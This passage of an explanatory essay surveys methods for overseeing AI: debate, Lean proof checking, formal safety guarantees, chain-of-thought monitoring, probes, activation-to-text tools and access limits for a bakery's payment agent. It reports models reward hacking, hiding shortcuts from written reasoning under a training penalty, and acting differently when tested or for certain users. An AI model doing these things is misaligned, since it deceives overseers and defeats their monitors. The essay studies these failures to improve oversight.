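The newest study with human judges gives debate some support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

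Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Groups that combined their judgements in a weighted vote did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate improved people's accuracy from below the 50% expected by chance to somewhat above it, but more than four in ten single judges still chose the false statement. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

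The results for AI judges were mixed. When no one tried to give the judges false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. AI judges matter because no company could hire enough people to judge the many millions of answers a model gives in training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's work, using programming and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can grade. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions was 7 to 16 percentage points higher than when the judge heard only the proposer, mostly because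 the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the pairings that didn't benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's claims as testimony rather than check them. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold without much effort before relying on a critic. The bakery's freelancer could have a second model look for an order that the tax routine gets wrong, then work out the tax on that order by hand.

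Developers can also use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained this way were less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's ratings. But Carro and colleagues cite another recent experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a frontier developer using such methods in production. Debate is a promising aid for some judges on some tasks, but nobody has yet shown that it works on systems far more capable than the judge.

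### A proof too long to read

Mathematics offers a way to check work without judging it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would take almost 24 years. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no explanatory paper and first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke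 and that the true length was about 60,000.

The next day, Lean's users and the maintainers of its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this because Lean relies on a trusted checker, a small and well-understood program that verifies work produced by something far more capable. Lean's checker, the kernel, accepts a step only if the step follows, by fixed logical rules, from definitions, axioms (basic assumptions), or theorems it has already accepted. The kernel doesn't need to understand the strategy behind the proof, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the steps.

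*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that once the files were ready, one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another in about 28 minutes, both on powerful computers. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

People have used formal proofs of this kind for decades, but they used to be extremely slow to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At the pace of the Kepler project, that would have taken people about 520 years of work. AI has made these proofs far faster to write, and the kernel checks them without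 any more human effort per line.

### What people still had to get right

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious first attempt to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

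That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally covered only whole numbers greater than zero and less than one, it would be true because there are no such numbers. The kernel would then accept a very short proof that has no bearing on Fermat's Last Theorem.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line. For every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. (In ordinary mathematics, the function has no value at 1.) *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement and the definitions behind it 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had also examined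 the statement carefully.

The Lean and Mathlib communities then had to rule out a mismatch between this statement and the one in Alpöge's files. They put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement. Dozens of people also compiled the files and got the same result. The checkers then ran on an exported copy that contained no working code, so any malicious instructions in the original files could not have interfered with the check.

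This comparison matters because proofs often come with claims they don't support. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of them came with Lean code for a theorem. In about 38 of those 290 papers (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that the papers "came with Lean proofs" could easily have assumed so.

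Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. How much people have to check therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof.

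The checker can also be wrong. A notice in *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) explains that in July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a bug that let Lean's kernel accept false statements. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that he had used it to publish an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report.

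Lean users guard against such bugs by running several checkers written by different people, hoping that no two share a fault. This works well against accidents, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in a second checker. Independent checkers therefore offer less protection against a capable system that deliberately tries to fool all of them.

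*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a better defence, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false statement. The proof relies on axioms of set theory, a common foundation for mathematics, so the guarantee holds only if those axioms are free of contradictions. The fastest check of the Riemann proof used this checker. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

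Verification also doesn't give people an explanation. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of AI, but it relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the Lean proof with only about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five working weeks, though they might not follow it. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. An overseer who only has to decide whether to accept a result can do so without an explanation.

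### From theorems to conduct

The bakery's owner would like a proof that her agent will never pay a fraudster. To get one, she would have to define fraud exactly and describe every supplier, email and bank account the agent might encounter. A proof checker could then confirm what follows from this description, but not that the description is accurate. A payment may also be gone before anyone looks at it, whereas a false proof does no harm while it waits to be checked.

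Some useful claims about conduct are as precise as a theorem. For example, an engineer could prove mathematically that "the payment software never sends more than $3,000 in a day," because the claim refers only to amounts that the software records. The difficulty is how far such proofs can extend.

Rice's theorem, a well-known result in computer science published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, seems to set a strict limit on checking programs. It states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

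Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would ever send a payment. Take any program that sends no payments, and add an instruction at the end to pay $1. The extended program sends a payment only if the original part finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, because a program could run the procedure on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

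In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the theory of computation to AI. They assume that a superintelligent system could run any program that a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strictly containing the system would require simulating such a program to find out whether it would do harm, which they conclude is impossible in theory as well as in practice.

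The mathematics is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. No checker can give the right answer for every program, but one can still approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including some harmless ones. Engineers can then write their programs so that a proof is easy, for instance by sending all payments through one short piece of code that enforces the limit. Similarly, no procedure can decide the truth of every mathematical statement, but Lean's kernel can check any proof that someone supplies.

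This reply works well for software designed to be checkable, but frontier models are not designed that way, and nobody knows how to prove that a large model will never recommend a harmful payment. *Containment Verification* (2026) therefore proposes proving that the software between the model and the outside world enforces the safety rules whatever the model outputs. Such a proof would hold even if the model were far more capable than its developers, because it assumes nothing about the model's behavior.

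A proof would cover only the rules that someone wrote down and the actions that pass through the verified software. For example, a bakery's AI agent could send $2,900 to a criminal posing as the flour supplier without exceeding a proven limit of $3,000 a day.

### AI with safety guarantees

Some researchers want to extend proof from simple limits to a system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows, with certainty or with a stated probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

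Suppose a program controls the dose from a medical infusion pump, and the doctors' specification is that the amount of a drug in the patient's body must never exceed 20 mg. In the world model, the body removes at least 10% of the drug every hour, and the pump can deliver at most 2 mg an hour. If the body contains at most 20 mg now, it will contain at most 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20 mg an hour later. The limit therefore holds for as long as the pump runs, whatever doses the program sets.

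A patient with kidney disease might remove only 5% an hour. The amount could then rise towards 40 mg, twice the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake, because the world model is wrong. If the patient is a child, for whom 20 mg is already too much, the specification is wrong. No verifier can detect either error, because it only checks whether the proof follows from these assumptions, not whether they are true of the patient.

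Defenders of the approach can reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a model that, where feasible, overestimates what could go wrong. The pump's designers could assume that patients remove as little as 1% of the drug an hour. To keep the amount below 20 mg, the pump could then deliver at most 0.2 mg an hour, a tenth of the original dose, which might be too little to help most patients. A more cautious world model makes the pump less useful, just as the bakery owner's agent is less useful when she withholds access from it.

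Doctors can measure how quickly a patient's body clears a drug, but it is much harder to state, let alone test, how an agent's emails and purchases affect a business. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also describes a more limited approach, in which developers extract part of what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that they can verify. It gives the example of a physicist, who could typically write down a method for steering a rocket but not how she recognises her mother's face. The tax routine is closer to steering a rocket, since tax rules are written down, while noticing that an email from the flour supplier sounds wrong is closer to recognising a face.

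AI systems can also write world models and specifications, just as they now write proofs. People would then have to check them, but they may not, given that definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups have gone unread. In mathematics, a wrong definition often makes the proof fail, which exposes the mistake. A wrong assumption about the world can instead make the proof succeed, as the claim that every patient removes at least 10% of the drug an hour does in the pump example.

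## Reading a system's reasoning and internal activity

A proof cannot show the bakery's owner whether her agent suspected that the flour supplier's email was a fraud. If a human bookkeeper had approved the payment, she could only ask him about it and decide whether to believe his answer. The company that trained the agent's model has a kind of access to it that no employer has ever had to an employee. It can read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and record the activity inside the network. It can also give the same email to a hundred fresh copies of the model and count how many approve the payment.

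### The case that AI is easy to control

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that this access makes AI easier to govern than people. People can influence one another only from the outside, through pay, punishment, persuasion and law. A developer can inspect every adjustable value in a neural network, and the training software calculates how to change each one to make a desired behaviour more likely. Developers can also run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a person, so methods of controlling AI should improve faster than methods of governing people. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered that figure much too low in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

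The two sides may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks wrote that he was "very optimistic" about staying safe with language models that are not much smarter than the smartest people. He worried most about systems far smarter than anyone, and couldn't tell whether the essay was meant to cover them. Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, also raises the concern that success with weaker systems is poor evidence about much stronger ones. Another commenter answered Marks that optimism about human-level models should carry over to a considerable degree. It might carry over if developers can use those models to build better safety tools, but they would then have to check the tools.

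Being able to change every value in the network also doesn't reveal which goal the model has learned. If people press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer pleases them, the model may learn to pursue either the button press or their pleasure. Its behaviour will look the same in both cases until it can get one without the other.

Belrose and Pope are right about what developers can do to a model, but much of the benefit depends on whether developers understand what they see. An engineer can copy a network exactly and print all its numerical values without knowing what any of them contributes to a decision about a flour supplier.

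### Written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or an AI monitor can read these steps and often learn what the model is trying to do. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, presented this as a promising alternative to checking agents by hand, which was unlikely to keep up as their work became longer and more complex. In one example, OpenAI caught a frontier model "reward hacking" while it was fixing a small code repository. Reward hacking means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for instance by making a test pass without repairing the fault it detects.

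Written reasoning stops being useful when the model leaves out what drove its decision, and training can cause this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The measurements, published in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used words associated with them, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

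A simple example shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 10 points if it succeeds, which happens 40% of the time, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 5 points. On average, an honest attempt then earns 4 points, taking the shortcut and mentioning it earns 5, and taking it without mentioning it earns 10. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so it favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

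If the number of shortcuts in Google's run rose as much as the signs of them, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end:

| | Start of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The model apparently kept mentioning most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or different words. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

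One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback of that policy is that a developer who reads something alarming in a model's reasoning can't simply train the model to stop writing it, so written reasoning is more useful for noticing faults than for correcting them.

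A penalty can distort a model's written reasoning even when the penalty isn't aimed at shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks they could cheat at. In some runs, they added a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. A model trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

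Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this ability than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. The ability doesn't show that a model is hiding anything, but harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good behavior when a model is better at controlling what it writes.

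Some of the newest models also have less need to write their reasoning down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can calculate a tax bill without showing its work might also assess a suspicious email without leaving a written record. To follow such decisions, developers have to look at the network's internal activity.

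### Probes

As a model processes text, each part of the network passes on long lists of numbers called activations. Engineers can record these numbers, but people can't understand them just by reading them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, try to work out what the activations represent.

A probe is one of the simplest tools for reading a model's internal activity. To build one that detects shortcuts, engineers collect activations from many cases in which the model took a shortcut and many in which it didn't, then fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alert if the total exceeds a threshold.

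Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and its threshold is 3. An activation of (2, 1, 4) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, so the probe raises an alert. An activation of (1, 2, 2) scores 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so it doesn't. This calculation takes far less computing power than having a second model read the transcript, so it is practical to check every step an agent takes.

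Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they take shortcuts, and that probes detect it efficiently in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the finding addresses the weakness that Google's accident exposed, because a probe can detect a shortcut that the model never mentions.

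Engineers need labelled examples to build a probe, so they can build one only for behaviour that someone has already recognised. A probe may also learn the wrong thing. If the model took most of its shortcuts on difficult tasks in those examples, the probe may detect difficulty instead. It would then flag honest work on hard problems and miss shortcuts on easy ones.

One way to test what a probe detects is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. For example, researchers have used probes to find where a model represents its assumptions about a user, then adjusted that activity to make the model less sycophantic. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, trained decoders to extract such assumptions from activations. A chatbot might infer that a user is paranoid,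 for instance, and then reinforce unfounded fears. The decoders identified the model's assumptions better than direct questioning did, and predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited its internal activity. These predictions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they suggest that the decoders picked up information the model actually used.

### Translating activity into words

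A probe answers one question that an engineer has thought of in advance. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, instead produces a description in ordinary language. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers record an activation from the model they want to study.
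2. One copy of the model receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. A second copy, which sees only the description, tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the two copies for making the reconstruction as close to the original as possible.

The second copy can succeed only if the description carries information about the activation. The method needs no labelled examples, so it can reveal things that engineers didn't know to look for. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the training data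 that caused the misbehaviour.

Researchers can score the reconstruction by the fraction of variation it preserves, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances from the average. Suppose one number in the activation is 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four occasions, and the second copy reconstructs it as 3, 3, 7 and 7. The squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances from the average of 5 add up to 20, so the score is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box*, a secondhand summary, gives scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the trained tools.

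A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the description is true. Training rewards only the accuracy of the reconstruction, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. A description can also include invented details. If the activation shows only that the user works in food, "a baker in Leeds" might help the second copy nearly as much as "someone in the food trade." BestHub reports that such inventions become more common as training continues. The description also loses a fifth of the variation, which could include what an overseer most needs to know.

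Other tools for reading activations are also noisy. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a method for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its work, largely by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results and filtering out spurious words. This filtering makes the output more reliable on average, but an overseer still can't be sure that the remaining words are right in a particular case.

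Interpretability researchers once hoped to avoid such problems by fully working out a network's mechanisms. Two leading teams have since adopted more modest goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was working better. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its production monitors, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

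That judgement is more credible because Anthropic built many of these tools and has good reason to want them to succeed. Still, a tool that is sometimes wrong can be a useful second check alongside monitors that read text.

Google's accident also suggests that developers should be careful about training a model to pass these tools' checks. If penalizing suspicious words can teach a model to avoid them, penalizing a suspicious activation might teach it to represent the same plan differently. This is an inference from evidence about written reasoning, and the effect on internal activity may be weaker.

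### Copies and repeated tests

Developers can also learn about a model without looking inside it, by changing one detail of a case and comparing what its copies decide. For example, an engineer could give the bakery's agent the flour supplier's email 200 times with the usual bank account and 200 times with a new one. If the agent approves 98% of the emails with the usual account and 97% of those with the new one, the change of account hardly affected its decisions, even if its written reasoning suggests otherwise.

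Repeated testing finds common faults but easily misses rare ones, as does reading a random sample of records. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of passing 3,000 tests in a row. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer still can't confidently rule out a failure rate slightly below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company's agents taking a million actions a day would fail nearly 1,000 times daily.

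This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. It might not if its answers depend on who is asking. Assistants often receive information that identifies the user. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives the model the email address on the user's account. In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), which Transluce also published, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether a user's identity changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to that identity.

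The researchers gave Claude 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups. The first group was well-known people in AI. The second had the same employers but made-up names, which separated the effect of the person from that of the organisation. The other two were celebrities from outside AI and invented members of the American public. For each identity, Claude received about 100 items on each of four tasks: predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an assistant's reply, and handling requests that might or might not be harmful.

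The average effect was small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. It refused requests about as often as with everyone else. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but no user would notice them in a single conversation.

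Some individuals produced much larger shifts. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that she or anyone else had sought different treatment, and think the effect was an accident of training. When they repeated the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again dominated the list, but different ones stood out and Askell ranked 45th.

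In the main study, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of responses and being tested in 1.5%. In a comparison of 24 models, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often wrote about who the user was, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, even though their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only recent model that clearly went against this trend, mentioning the user in 63% of cases.

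The study measured what models said they would do and how they answered set questions, so it doesn't show that an agent would treat a safety researcher's money differently from the bakery owner's. The researchers dropped several tasks, mostly ones with clear-cut answers, after a pilot found no effect on them. In the grading task, three of four detailed marking guides closed the gap. Models therefore seem most sensitive to identity when the right answer is a matter of judgement.

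The results still pose a problem for testers, because the people who produced the largest shifts are among those most likely to examine a model. A safety researcher who tests Claude under her own name may see it behave slightly differently than it does for her neighbours. Tests with invented names and companies, however, can miss how a model treats real and powerful people. Running each test under several identities would reveal these differences and take only more computing power, though nobody can vary every detail that a model might react to.

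### How much of the information gap remains

These tools help most after something goes wrong. An investigator who knows which payment was fraudulent can retrieve everything the agent read, compare its written reasoning with its activations, and rerun the decision with one detail changed. If all three support the same explanation, the investigator may understand the agent's decision better than a bank could understand a dishonest clerk's. Lindsey counts such investigations among the main reasons for Anthropic's new priorities.

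The tools reveal less when a developer uses them to monitor a running system. They can catch many instances of a known fault, including some that the model never mentions, but it is hard to count the ones they miss. They are weakest as evidence that a system has no hidden fault, because a system with a rare or unfamiliar fault can still produce a normal chain of thought, trigger no probe and give 3,000 good test results. A developer can therefore get much of the missing information about a particular past decision, but only some of it about what the system is doing now or will do next.

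Most of this access also belongs to the company that trained the model. The bakery's freelancer can rerun the agent on old emails, but he can't record the activations of a model he reaches over the internet, and he may not see its full reasoning. Zhong and colleagues had only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning. Unless the company shares what it finds, the information gap remains nearly as wide as before for the freelancer and the bakery's owner.

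## Limiting what a system can see and do

The bakery's freelancer can't look inside the model behind the agent, but he decides which passwords the agent gets. For more than half a century, security engineers have limited the access of programs they don't fully trust. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on withholding power from AI systems because such limits work even when no one knows what a program will try to do.

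### Least privilege and separation of duties

By 1975 people often shared a computer, and its owner needed to control who could read or change what. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for this. One is least privilege, under which every program and user gets only the access that the job requires. In an airline, for example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger list, but only for her own flights. The reservation clerk can't print a list, so if the police ask him for one, he has to refer them to a manager.

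Least privilege limits the damage from an error and makes errors easier to trace. An investigator looking into a theft has to examine 40 programs if all 40 can move money, but can start with a single program if it is the only one that can.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended mechanisms that need two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or breach of trust can open them. Accountants apply a similar rule, separation of duties, by having one person add suppliers to the books and another pay them. But a second key adds little protection if both holders make the same mistakes, as two copies of one AI model may well do, so the second key should belong to a person or a different model.

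Another principle is to start from no access and list what is allowed. If an engineer leaves something off a list of permissions, the program can't do its job and someone soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions lets the program do something it shouldn't, perhaps without anyone noticing. A list of permissions suits AI agents particularly well because nobody can list everything an agent might try.

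### Programs that handle secrets

A program can also misuse data it needs for its work. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but the customer will generally see no sign that the program has secretly sent its owner the data. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

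Total isolation would stop a program from leaking data, because the program would remember nothing from one use to the next and never call another program. But Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical", partly because programs need the supervisor, the software that runs the computer (now called the operating system). He proposed letting a confined program call only programs that the customer trusts or that are confined themselves. The supervisor would then have to block every route by which data could leak, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every route in even a moderately complex system. Blocking them all might also be inefficient, since it can mean deliberately slowing the program down. A customer who can tolerate some leakage could instead limit how much data gets out.

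AI agents usually break both conditions of total isolation. The bakery's agent draws on three years of correspondence and writes to suppliers, and much of its value comes from doing so. The freelancer can still confine parts of the agent's work. To calculate wages, he could start a fresh copy that receives only hours and pay rates, returns a list of amounts and has no access to email or the web. The company that hosts the model would still receive the data, so the bakery would have to trust that company much as Lampson's customer has to trust the supervisor.

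### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent is about to pay the flour supplier's $1,800 invoice. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes standards for much of what should happen next.

The payment software first has to establish which program is requesting the payment. The agent should have its own identity, linked to the owner's but separate from it. Many people give an agent their own password, so the records list the owner as having made the payment even when the agent made it. SPIFFE, one standard for this, gives programs identities that other software can check cryptographically. It works best inside a company. An online shop may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent, and work on a standard for distinguishing them is still at an early stage.

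The software then checks whether the agent has permission for this task. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, an account holder can give a program limited access without handing over a password. These permissions are traditionally broad, such as "make payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more specific ones, such as "pay this supplier up to $1,800". If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first had. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to pass such limits along with the job.

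If the agent has permission, it receives a credential called a token, which it presents with its request. The token should expire soon, for example after ten minutes, because a thief could use a stolen key that lasts a year for up to 52,560 times as long. NIST warns that long-lived keys are often left unprotected in files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. Engineers can also tie a token to a secret that only the agent's software holds, which makes a copied token much less useful.

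A routine payment to a known supplier can go through without approval, but a person should approve anything irreversible, such as a payment to a new bank account. NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The person can approve a plan for the whole job in advance instead of each step. Engineers can also make more actions reversible. If the software holds every payment for 24 hours and keeps deleted files for 30 days, the owner can undo most mistakes and has fewer requests to read.

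A separate machine should record each step in a log that the agent can't alter. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks its match with the next one. In the NIST discussion paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions. Intent is much harder to record. The payment software can record that $1,800 left the account, but the reasons have to come from the agent, so they have the same weaknesses as any model's written reasoning.

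Finally, the owner needs a way to revoke the agent's access. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that letting a user finish may expose sensitive data, while cutting the user off at once may be very disruptive. If the owner stops the agent halfway through the payroll, for instance, half her staff go unpaid. With short-lived tokens, access ends within a few minutes, provided the software issues no new ones. But revoking access doesn't delete the agent's copies of old emails or recall the messages it has sent.

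### The same agent with and without limits

Suppose the bakery has $60,000 in its current account and $140,000 in savings. In one arrangement, the agent uses the owner's login and can open everything she can. In the other, the freelancer divides the work between two copies of the agent, one that pays suppliers and one that maintains the web shop's code, and gives each only the access its task needs.

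| | Access to everything | Access limited to the task |
|---|---|---|
| What it could learn | Every email, wage, customer address and bank balance | Payments copy: orders, invoices and delivery notes. Code copy: the shop's code and made-up test orders |
| Most it could pay out in a weekend | $200,000, to anyone | $6,000, to approved suppliers only |
| Damage to the web shop | Could break the live shop and delete the backups | Could propose a faulty change, but not install it or touch the backups |
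| Work it could no longer do | None | Pay new suppliers, repair the shop overnight, compare emails with accounts |

The $6,000 comes from a limit of $3,000 a day. The bakery is also more likely to recover money from a supplier it knows than from a stranger. As with Ashby's discount buttons, the owner needs fewer remedies when the agent can do fewer things.

Limits also prevent useful work. If the shop breaks down the day after the freelancer's weekly visit, it may stay down for six days, even though an agent with full access could have repaired it in minutes. Less information can also make the agent's decisions worse. The payments copy sees the new bank account on the flour supplier's invoice, but not the oddly worded email that announced the change.

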